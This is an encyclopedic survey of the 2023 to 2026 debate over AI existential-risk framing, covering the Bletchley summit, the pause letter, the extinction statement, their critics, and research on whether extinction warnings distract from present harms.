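# Convergent criticism of AI existential-risk framing and the Bletchley safety agenda, 2023 to 2026

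## The Bletchley agenda and its critics

The UK government held the first global summit on AI safety, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Milton Keynes. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted governments to study severe risks from the most capable AI systems, test those systems and eventually agree limits on them. This programme, the Bletchley agenda, drew opposition from researchers on discrimination, investors who wanted AI built faster, companies that give their models away, and governments with other priorities.

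### What the UK government set out to do

Officials confined the summit to frontier AI. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, described frontier models as ones that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the best of the day, so the term covers different models as the technology advances. The government left room for some narrower systems with dangerous abilities. The word "frontier" came partly from industry. Four AI companies had used it in July 2023 when they launched a joint body, and the UK government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

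Officials chose two classes of frontier AI risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm, for example to prepare a biological attack or break into critical computer networks. Loss of control means that an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot correct it. The main programme excluded bias, misinformation and mass automation. The UK government did not deny that these mattered, but reasoned that other international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were already working on them and that each country had its own domestic process. Much of the later criticism stems from this choice.

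Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India and France, agreed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union on the first day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and places a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the developers of unusually powerful systems. The participants committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to developing national policies based on it, though these policies could differ between countries.

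The Bletchley Declaration set no limits on any model and does not mention extinction. One of its paragraphs deals with fairness, privacy, bias and human rights, all of which the signatories called "critically important".

More concrete results came on the second day. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to evaluate advanced systems, carry out safety research and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. It had no regulatory powers, would not certify any system as safe and would not decide whether a company could release one. Ministers listed four subjects for its early tests:

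- abilities that would help an attacker, such as knowledge of biology or chemistry
- effects on society, including biased output and systematic discrimination
- the strength of the safeguards around a model
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without help.

The summit had mostly left the second of these subjects to others, so the institute's remit was wider than the summit's. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute and is part of the Cabinet Office. The United States announced its own safety institute during the summit.

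Ten countries and the EU also reached an arrangement with leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French company Mistral AI. They would work together to test the next generation of models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China and India had joined the declaration but were not part of this arrangement. Sunak said that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework", but Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that the arrangement was non-binding.

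The last product was a scientific report, which the UK government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead. The government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the report to summarising existing research on frontier AI, without making policy recommendations. The project became the International AI Safety Report.

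The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records participants' proposals to turn voluntary promises into law, to treat some models as dangerous until their developers prove otherwise, and to let governments test models during training. The roughly 150 participants adopted none of these proposals and left them for later summits. They also disagreed about which risks should come first. The agenda that critics later attacked therefore consisted of study and testing, while limits on models remained an ambition.

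### The vocabulary of the dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Existential-risk framing presents extinction or loss of control as the main reason to govern AI. Two open letters had brought that framing to a wide public earlier in 2023, one calling for a pause in training the most powerful models and the other explicitly mentioning extinction. Sunak took up the theme in a speech a few days before the summit. The official papers were more guarded. In its plan for the institute, the UK government went no further than reporting that some experts feared a loss of control with "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that delegates at Bletchley regarded current systems as fairly easy to control and as no existential risk.

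The meaning of "existential" is itself disputed. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out that people worried about rogue AI use the word for human extinction, while many AI-ethics researchers also use it for threats to particular people or communities. US vice president Kamala Harris used it in the wider sense at the US embassy in London on the first day of the summit. She described an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

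Two ideas from moral philosophy come up constantly because many people who work on extinction risk hold them. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation, and its donors are large funders of AI-safety work. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. If people not yet born count as much as people alive today, then extinction would also prevent all their lives, and even a small chance of it matters a great deal. But a person can fear extinction from AI without accepting either idea, since the danger to the eight billion people alive today would seem reason enough.

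A model has open weights when its developer publishes the weights, or parameters, which are the numbers the model acquires in training. Anyone can then download the model and study, run or modify it without permission, and the developer cannot take it back. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) show that this loss of control troubled participants in one session at Bletchley. According to CSIS, most of the unease concerned Meta's Llama 2.

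### Who the critics were

AI-ethics critics gave priority to present harms: discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and the concentration of power in a few companies. They included Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI policy; and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They wanted rules for systems already in use and companies held accountable for them. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Strait criticised the summit's use of the word "frontier", calling it "an undefinable moving-target term". He objected that rules written for frontier models would miss the ones people were already using. His point about scope is fair, though the AI Safety Institute's plan to test for discrimination partly addresses it.

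Accelerationists wanted AI built faster and with few new rules. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made the case in the June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as Beff Jezos, helped found "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, whose name is a play on effective altruism. This group saw delay as the danger. Many AI-ethics critics thought testing before release was too little, but accelerationists saw it as the first step towards requiring developers to have a licence.

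Openness advocates cared most about the right to publish model weights. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, publicly defended it throughout 2023, and Mistral AI built its early reputation on models that anyone could download. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford asked policymakers to consider how much danger open models add to what people can already do with other tools. These advocates could accept a good deal of safety research, as long as the rules did not make open release impossible.

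Unlike critics such as columnists and investors, the sceptical governments were part of the process and could host summits and write their programmes. France, India and the United States all joined the declaration. France wanted a broader agenda and a strong industry of its own, and open-source AI was already a core part of its national strategy, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. India's main concern was access to the technology and its use in development. The United States helped build the Bletchley institutions under President Biden and became a sceptic only after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

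### More than two camps

Press coverage in 2023 and 2024 often reduced the debate to two sides, one worried about present-day bias and the other about future extinction. Bristow and colleagues describe these stereotypes, which they call Ethics and Alignment, in order to challenge them. Some of the disagreement is real. People close to the Alignment stereotype think developers will eventually be able to build agents no one can control, while people close to Ethics consider the chance of this negligible for the foreseeable future. Their values also differ. Alignment work tends to count everyone's interests, including those of future people, while Ethics work gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

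Yet both sides believe that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both want strong regulation, often through the same measures. Many people belong to neither side. Bristow and colleagues list e/acc, the open-source community, the majority world (countries outside the rich West), security specialists, start-up investors, libertarians and others, and they know of no complete map. They cite Andreessen's essay as an example of a mix of positions that fits neither stereotype. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also fits neither. When he proposed "d/acc" in November 2023, he wanted faster progress, above all in technologies that help people defend themselves, but he also took the risk of extinction seriously.

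The four groups of critics also overlap. Andreessen favoured both open models and rapid development. France was both a sceptical government and a defender of openness. AI-ethics critics agreed with many accelerationists that talk of extinction could help large companies shape regulation in their own favour, but their preferred remedy was much closer to that of the frontier-safety advocates, who want policy to put severe risks from frontier AI first. Critics sometimes took part in the summit's preparations. The expert reviewers of *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, included both Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for challenging inflated claims about AI.

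*Views on AI aren't binary* is limited as evidence because Bristow and colleagues worked from published arguments, not a survey, and wrote in the hope of encouraging reconciliation. The paper shows that mixed positions exist, but not how common they are or how much influence their holders had on any government.

### From safety to impact

The summit's title changed with each host city. In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing arrangement described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes for Paris, of which "Trust in AI" was closest to the Bletchley programme. According to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*, safety was no longer the central pillar. For New Delhi, the Indian government chose three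 guiding principles, which the Press Information Bureau explained as human-centred AI, environmental sustainability and inclusive growth. "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of seven working areas under these principles, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI programme. Switzerland will host the next summit, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announced its theme in August 2026.

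| Place and date | Official name | Stated theme |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Safety of frontier AI, especially misuse and loss of control |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public service AI, future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, global governance |
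| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | India–AI Impact Summit | People, Planet, Progress |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva AI Summit | Bridging Innovation and Trust |

The table does not show whether or how critics with opposed aims together weakened the Bletchley agenda. Each host chooses a title to suit itself, and a new president in Washington or competition for investment could have changed the summits without the critics. The agenda also weakened unevenly. Safety became less prominent in the programme, but the British institute survived and Bengio's group published a second report shortly before the New Delhi meeting. Crediting or blaming the critics would require evidence that their arguments reached the people who set the programme, and that those people would otherwise have chosen differently.

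## The pause letter and the extinction statement, March to June 2023

The two open letters of spring 2023 appeared about ten weeks apart. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, asked AI companies to pause. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Critics replied to both within days.

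### What the two texts asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that included every major developer, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write common safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. Other AI research could continue.

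The institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. These requests caused little argument. Critics mostly attacked the institute's reasoning, which it had put as questions about whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda, whether to automate every job, whether to build minds that might replace humans, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

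The threshold for the pause was vague. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the institute had not said how to measure a model's power or how anyone would verify a halt. The institute answered in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some limit, but it did not propose a number.

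On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, one sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no demand. In a preamble, the center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted them to know how many others took these risks seriously. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on one than on a long letter.

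The statement made no demand, so it could attract people whom the pause letter had asked to stop work. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signers. The pause letter also had business signers, such as Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, but they did not run the three laboratories most relevant to its demand. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed the May statement, and Yoshua Bengio signed both texts.

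The statement's brevity also concealed differences between signers. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, reported that the security expert Bruce Schneier had published something close to a retraction. Schneier had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not of the word "extinction". Rishi Sunak shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully".

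Signature counts for the pause letter vary widely, partly because people kept signing. Kahn reported more than 1,100 on 29 March, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 two days later. By May, *Why They're Worried*, by the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023), put the total above 50,000, but the institute's own page now shows 31,810. The higher figure may include names that nobody had verified, though this is a guess. The institute admitted that the letter had spread on social media before its planned release and that people had maliciously added others' names, and it then improved its checks. Its count is therefore safer to use. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the extinction statement had more than 350 signers on the day it came out.

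### The reply from AI ethics

The first work cited in the Future of Life Institute's letter was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote the paper. Gebru and Mitchell had worked on AI ethics at Google, and the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru.

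The institute used the paper to support its opening claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. Gebru complained that the letter's writers "say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper", as NDTV reported. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence in question, not the whole letter. His reply does not answer Gebru, who objected to that sentence. The 2021 paper warned that people mistake fluent text for the work of a mind, and it did not find that the models had anything like human intelligence.

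The four authors published a joint reply on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and had proposed several of them in 2021, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced, they argued that hype does harm because people who believe a sentient being produces a chatbot's answers will trust those answers too readily and will treat the system, rather than the company that built it, as responsible. The four also objected to the institute's longtermism. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, they asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour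 practices.

Bender added on Twitter that the dangers came from concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural environment, and had never come from AI being too powerful. But she also pointed out that the 2021 paper had criticised the rush to larger models. She and the Future of Life Institute therefore both wanted the race to slow, though they disagreed about why.

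Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the institute had also cited, is harder to class as a critic of existential-risk framing. In her research, she found that present-day AI could affect how people make decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". She accepted the concern with existential threats but thought systems already in use could lead to them, and she also wanted lesser harms to get more attention.

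The institute replied in its FAQs that it did worry about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation, economic concentration and environmental damage. It had supported the EU's AI Act and a US government framework for managing AI risk, and it denied that the two sets of problems were mutually exclusive. This is a fair answer to the charge of indifference, but whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from other harms, regardless of intent, is a separate empirical question.

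### Kapoor and Narayanan rewrite the risks

In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, Sayash Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan agreed with the Future of Life Institute that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main areas of risk. But they replaced the feared future in each of the letter's questions with a problem they could already observe.

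On misinformation, they argued that the hard part of propaganda is distributing it, not writing it. Capable open models had been available for some time without any prominent use for disinformation. They worried more about ordinary users trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that a model's high score on a bar exam is much evidence of its usefulness at work. They called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a product's powers and so helps its maker. They saw the harm to workers as a transfer of power to companies. Image generators had used artists' work without paying or crediting them, and the people who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. A pause would not compensate either group, but a tax on AI companies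 could at least fund the arts.

The two accepted that someone should think about long-term effects, but said that worry about loss of control had diverted resources from security. Users had already extracted confidential details from nearly every chatbot. Even without a more capable model, an assistant with access to personal accounts could leak data, take harmful actions or spread a worm across the internet.

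Kapoor and Narayanan argued against the pause itself on the grounds that language models are harder to restrict than nuclear weapons, which are expensive and difficult to build. Language models were becoming cheaper, and knowledge of how to build them had spread. A compressed, four-gigabyte version of Meta's LLaMA, roughly in the class of GPT-3, ran on a 2020 laptop. Instead of a pause, they preferred product-safety and consumer-protection rules suited to each use, such as search or medicine.

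Kapoor and Narayanan's laptop example is weaker than it looks. It shows that nobody could recall models at the level of GPT-3, but the Future of Life Institute wanted to halt only the training of models beyond GPT-4, which it said very few developers could do. Kapoor and Narayanan also thought a pause would achieve little because they believed that size was no longer the main source of new abilities, and that new risks would come mostly from the thousands of applications built on existing models. Much of their argument against a pause depended on this forecast.

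### The Nature editorial

The journal Nature joined the critics in June with an editorial headed *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, republished the passage. Its director, Amba Kak, told Nature that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

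The editorial ended by dismissing "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called this irresponsible. Huw Price is a philosopher who helped lead Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly, a historian, was then its director. They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also argued that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Their example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in the cold.

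Price and Connelly suggested roughly one in ten million as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might destroy the species. They based it on commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and, they assumed, some three serious accidents a year. AI has no comparable record of safe and unsafe launches, so the figure reflects how cautious they wanted people to be and cannot help anyone estimate the danger.

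Price and Connelly argued only that Nature lacked the expertise to rule out the risk, not that the risk was real. They seem right about that, since several leading AI scientists had just signed a statement warning of it. But they barely engaged with the editors' first argument, that extinction talk could speed up an arms race, which could be true even if the talk is well founded.

### Ng and LeCun

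Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of Landing AI, attacked the pause because he expected AI to do a great deal of good. He wrote on Twitter that a moratorium was "a terrible idea" because new applications were already helping people in education, healthcare and food. He saw no realistic way to enforce a halt without governments, and Kahn reported that Ng thought it would be anti-competitive and "awful innovation policy" for governments to pause technologies they did not understand.

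A week after the extinction statement, Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He acknowledged bias, inaccurate output, job losses and concentrated power, but judged AI's net effect hugely positive. To support his doubts, he cited Bender, who called doomsaying a distraction from discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation, and Marc Andreessen, who described fear of AI in a new essay as the latest in a long series of moral panics. Ng said he worried more about jobs than Andreessen did. He did not mention that Bender and Andreessen wanted opposite things from government.

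Ng's letter, a newsletter for people interested in machine learning, is one of the earliest places where the two lines of criticism appear together. Ng, a technologist, borrowed from AI-ethics critics without adopting their programme. Nothing in the letter suggests that the critics had coordinated. Ng left open the possibility of changing his mind and promised to speak to people who could explain the danger to him.

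Yann LeCun signed neither text. In March he wrote on Twitter that he disagreed with the pause letter's premise, and in April he and Ng argued against it in an online broadcast. LeCun accepted rules for products that reach the public but opposed restrictions on research and development, which he thought would slow the work that makes AI safer. When the extinction statement appeared, he replied that superhuman AI did not exist, and that it was premature to discuss how to make it safe before anyone had a basic design for a system as intelligent as a dog.

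Signers thought the critics had exaggerated the scope of the pause. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on the draft, complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that people misread the letter as a ban on AI research. The text supports Russell, although a halt to the largest training runs would have stopped some research. The deeper disagreement with LeCun was about timing. The institute assumed that machines as capable as people were achievable, and sooner than many expected, but it admitted that it might be wrong. Early safety rules would fit the eventual machines badly if LeCun was right that such machines were far off, but if he was wrong, waiting for a design would leave little time to write the rules.

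### A philosopher, an open-source advocate and a critic of hype

On the day the extinction statement came out, Narayanan published a response with Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning and builds open-source software for it. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) granted that recent progress had perhaps made it more likely that a future system would wipe out humanity, but denied that this made preventing extinction from AI a global priority.

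They argued first that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, but much earlier and so with greater probability. They feared executives most, because history suggests that the greatest risks come from people who use a technology to gather wealth and power. The industry leaders who signed the statement were well placed to do this, and the regulations they proposed would strengthen their position.

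They then argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. If the danger was further off and depended on an unforeseeable scientific advance, other risks from AI were more urgent. They believed most signers held the second view.

The dilemma leaves out a middle position. A person may be unsure when dangerous systems will arrive but think that preparation takes years. It would then be sensible to start work early on a distant risk, but not to close every data centre. Governments prepare for pandemics on this basis. Lazar and colleagues partly accepted the point, because they wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and be ready for new ones, and they endorsed precaution against harms that had not yet occurred. They also asked whether a democratic majority wanted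 anyone to build such powerful systems at all, which goes well beyond a six-month pause.

Even this early, an open-source advocate and a philosopher could sign the same text. Both were suspicious of concentrated control, which allowed them to leave aside how freely developers should release models, a subject the essay does not address.

### Where the critics agreed

The table compares the critics' positions between March and June 2023. Some of them did not address all four subjects.

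| Critic | Are the feared systems plausible? | Who is to blame? | What should happen now? | Would a pause help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Parrots authors | No; "powerful digital minds" are imaginary | Companies that build and deploy AI | Rules on transparency, accountability and labour | They attacked the reasons for it; Mitchell found the threshold unclear |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Speculative, though long-term effects deserve thought | Companies that exploit labour and exaggerate their products | Product safety and consumer protection | No; models are too cheap and widespread to contain |
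| Nature's editors | Not a constructive subject | Technology firms and a narrow circle of experts | Action on existing risks, with more people involved | Not their subject |
| Ng | He could see no route to extinction | Mainly governments, if they halt what they do not understand | Build useful applications; regulate privacy, transparency and competition | No; it would hold back a beneficial technology |
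| LeCun | Not with any known design | No particular culprit | Regulate products and leave research free | No; it would slow the growth of knowledge |
| Lazar and colleagues | Possible, after an unforeseen scientific advance | People who control AI, including executives who signed | Institutions for present risks that can adapt to new ones | Only a near danger would justify a halt, and then a total one |

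All the critics in the table wanted extinction to get less attention. Most also wanted regulators to look at products already on the market, and even Ng complained that imaginary nuclear launches took time away from privacy and antitrust law. A minister who read only the conclusions might have thought the critics shared a programme.

These critics objected for conflicting reasons. Ng opposed the pause because he expected it to slow AI down, while Kapoor and Narayanan opposed it because they expected it to fail. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors thought that companies oversold their systems, but Ng expected those systems to transform medicine and education. Lazar and colleagues were willing to ask whether society should build very powerful AI, and LeCun wanted researchers to be free to pursue it. Refuting one critic's argument would therefore not answer the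 others, and a government that satisfied one critic could easily anger another.

### What the signers believed

Both sides tended to treat the signers as a single group afraid of extinction. Struckman and Kupiec checked this in April and May by emailing the pause letter's first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT, 143 messages in all. Thirty-seven people contributed, and 21 of them gave interviews. They lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

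Almost none of the signatories interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger". Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, told the interviewers that people sign a document like this if they agree with it on average.

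Many of their worries resembled those of the letter's critics. Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Others raised misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the treatment of content moderators in poor countries, much as Kapoor and Narayanan were about the workers behind ChatGPT. A minority feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a one per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

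Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a university course and warned of its very small sample and strong bias. About three quarters of the people they contacted did not take part, and signers with reservations may have been more willing to explain themselves. The results cannot establish what share of all signers feared extinction, but they do show that a signature was poor evidence of that fear, even among the experts the institute had approached first.

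Most interviewees had signed the letter to draw attention. Some wanted regulators to act, others wanted the public to notice, and a few hoped to give companies an excuse for caution. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, believed the letter was already giving companies that excuse. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, was glad of the press coverage and wanted regulators to be able to inspect training data. Although he had signed a call for OpenAI to stop training more powerful models, he told the interviewers that he did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing.

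## Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

The distraction argument is that attention to extinction risk takes attention or resources from present harms. Emily Bender and the editors of Nature had made it by the end of June 2023, and Timnit Gebru was still making it in 2026. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

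In its simplest form, the argument has three premises:

1. There is a fixed amount of attention, money and time for the dangers of AI.
2. Warnings about extinction use some of it.
3. Without the warnings, that share would have gone to present harms.

If all three premises are true, present harms get less than they otherwise would. Hardly anyone disputes the second, but the first is doubtful. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) shows why with a simple model. If the combined size of AI safety and AI ethics is fixed, any gain for safety is an equal loss for ethics. But warnings about extinction could also draw new people and donors to the whole subject, and ethics then gains whenever the total grows by more than safety does. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, considered the choice between these two cases an empirical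 question that nobody had yet answered.

Critics often leave open what the warnings are supposed to use up. There are at least four possibilities, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- **Public concern.** Experiments can compare people who have just read about extinction with people who have not.
- **Media coverage.** Researchers can count articles on each subject before and after a wave of warnings.
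- **Money and talent.** Grants and research papers show where resources went, but someone must also estimate where they would have gone otherwise.
- **Lawmakers' time.** Bills, official reports and meeting agendas record what governments dealt with.

### The causal claims

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a more elaborate argument from articles and interviews in the popular media. Its first premise is that discussing extinction increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second premise is that these effects would distract from the harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from these premises, so anyone who rejects it has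 to reject at least one of them.

Both premises are claims about cause and effect. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether the pattern exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. They also pointed out that executives had long dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down.

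Some US policies have been cited as counterexamples to the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses.

Swoboda and colleagues rejected the second premise as a general rule because attention is not always zero-sum, but they conceded that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction might expect to achieve little.

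This analysis shows that critics had not established their causal claims, but it does not show that the claims are false. Some of the evidence against them is thin. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, who called biased pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable", to question whether companies steer discussion towards the future. One apology for a faulty product is little evidence of how an industry lobbies. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

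### Public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first version directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice.

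In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in tone.

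Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they judged what AI was capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. The third study included all three questions.

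The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the scale. The adjusted P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants judged | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
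| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first study, they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of what distraction would do. In the third study, all the groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them, but rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

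One result does favour the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Perhaps harms such as biased hiring tools seem less serious when compared with extinction. The larger third study did not find this drop, and a rough calculation from its figures suggests that a true drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. But the third study included no Britons, so it did not repeat the test in the country that hosted the first summit.

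In 2023, Arvind Narayanan argued that worry about loss of control diverted resources from security. He later praised Hoes and Gilardi's research and wrote, in a post reproduced in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the opinions of individuals, which they had studied, from the coalitions that lobby governments. He no longer believed the distraction argument applied to coalitions either, because since Biden's executive order he had often seen the safety and ethics camps benefit from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

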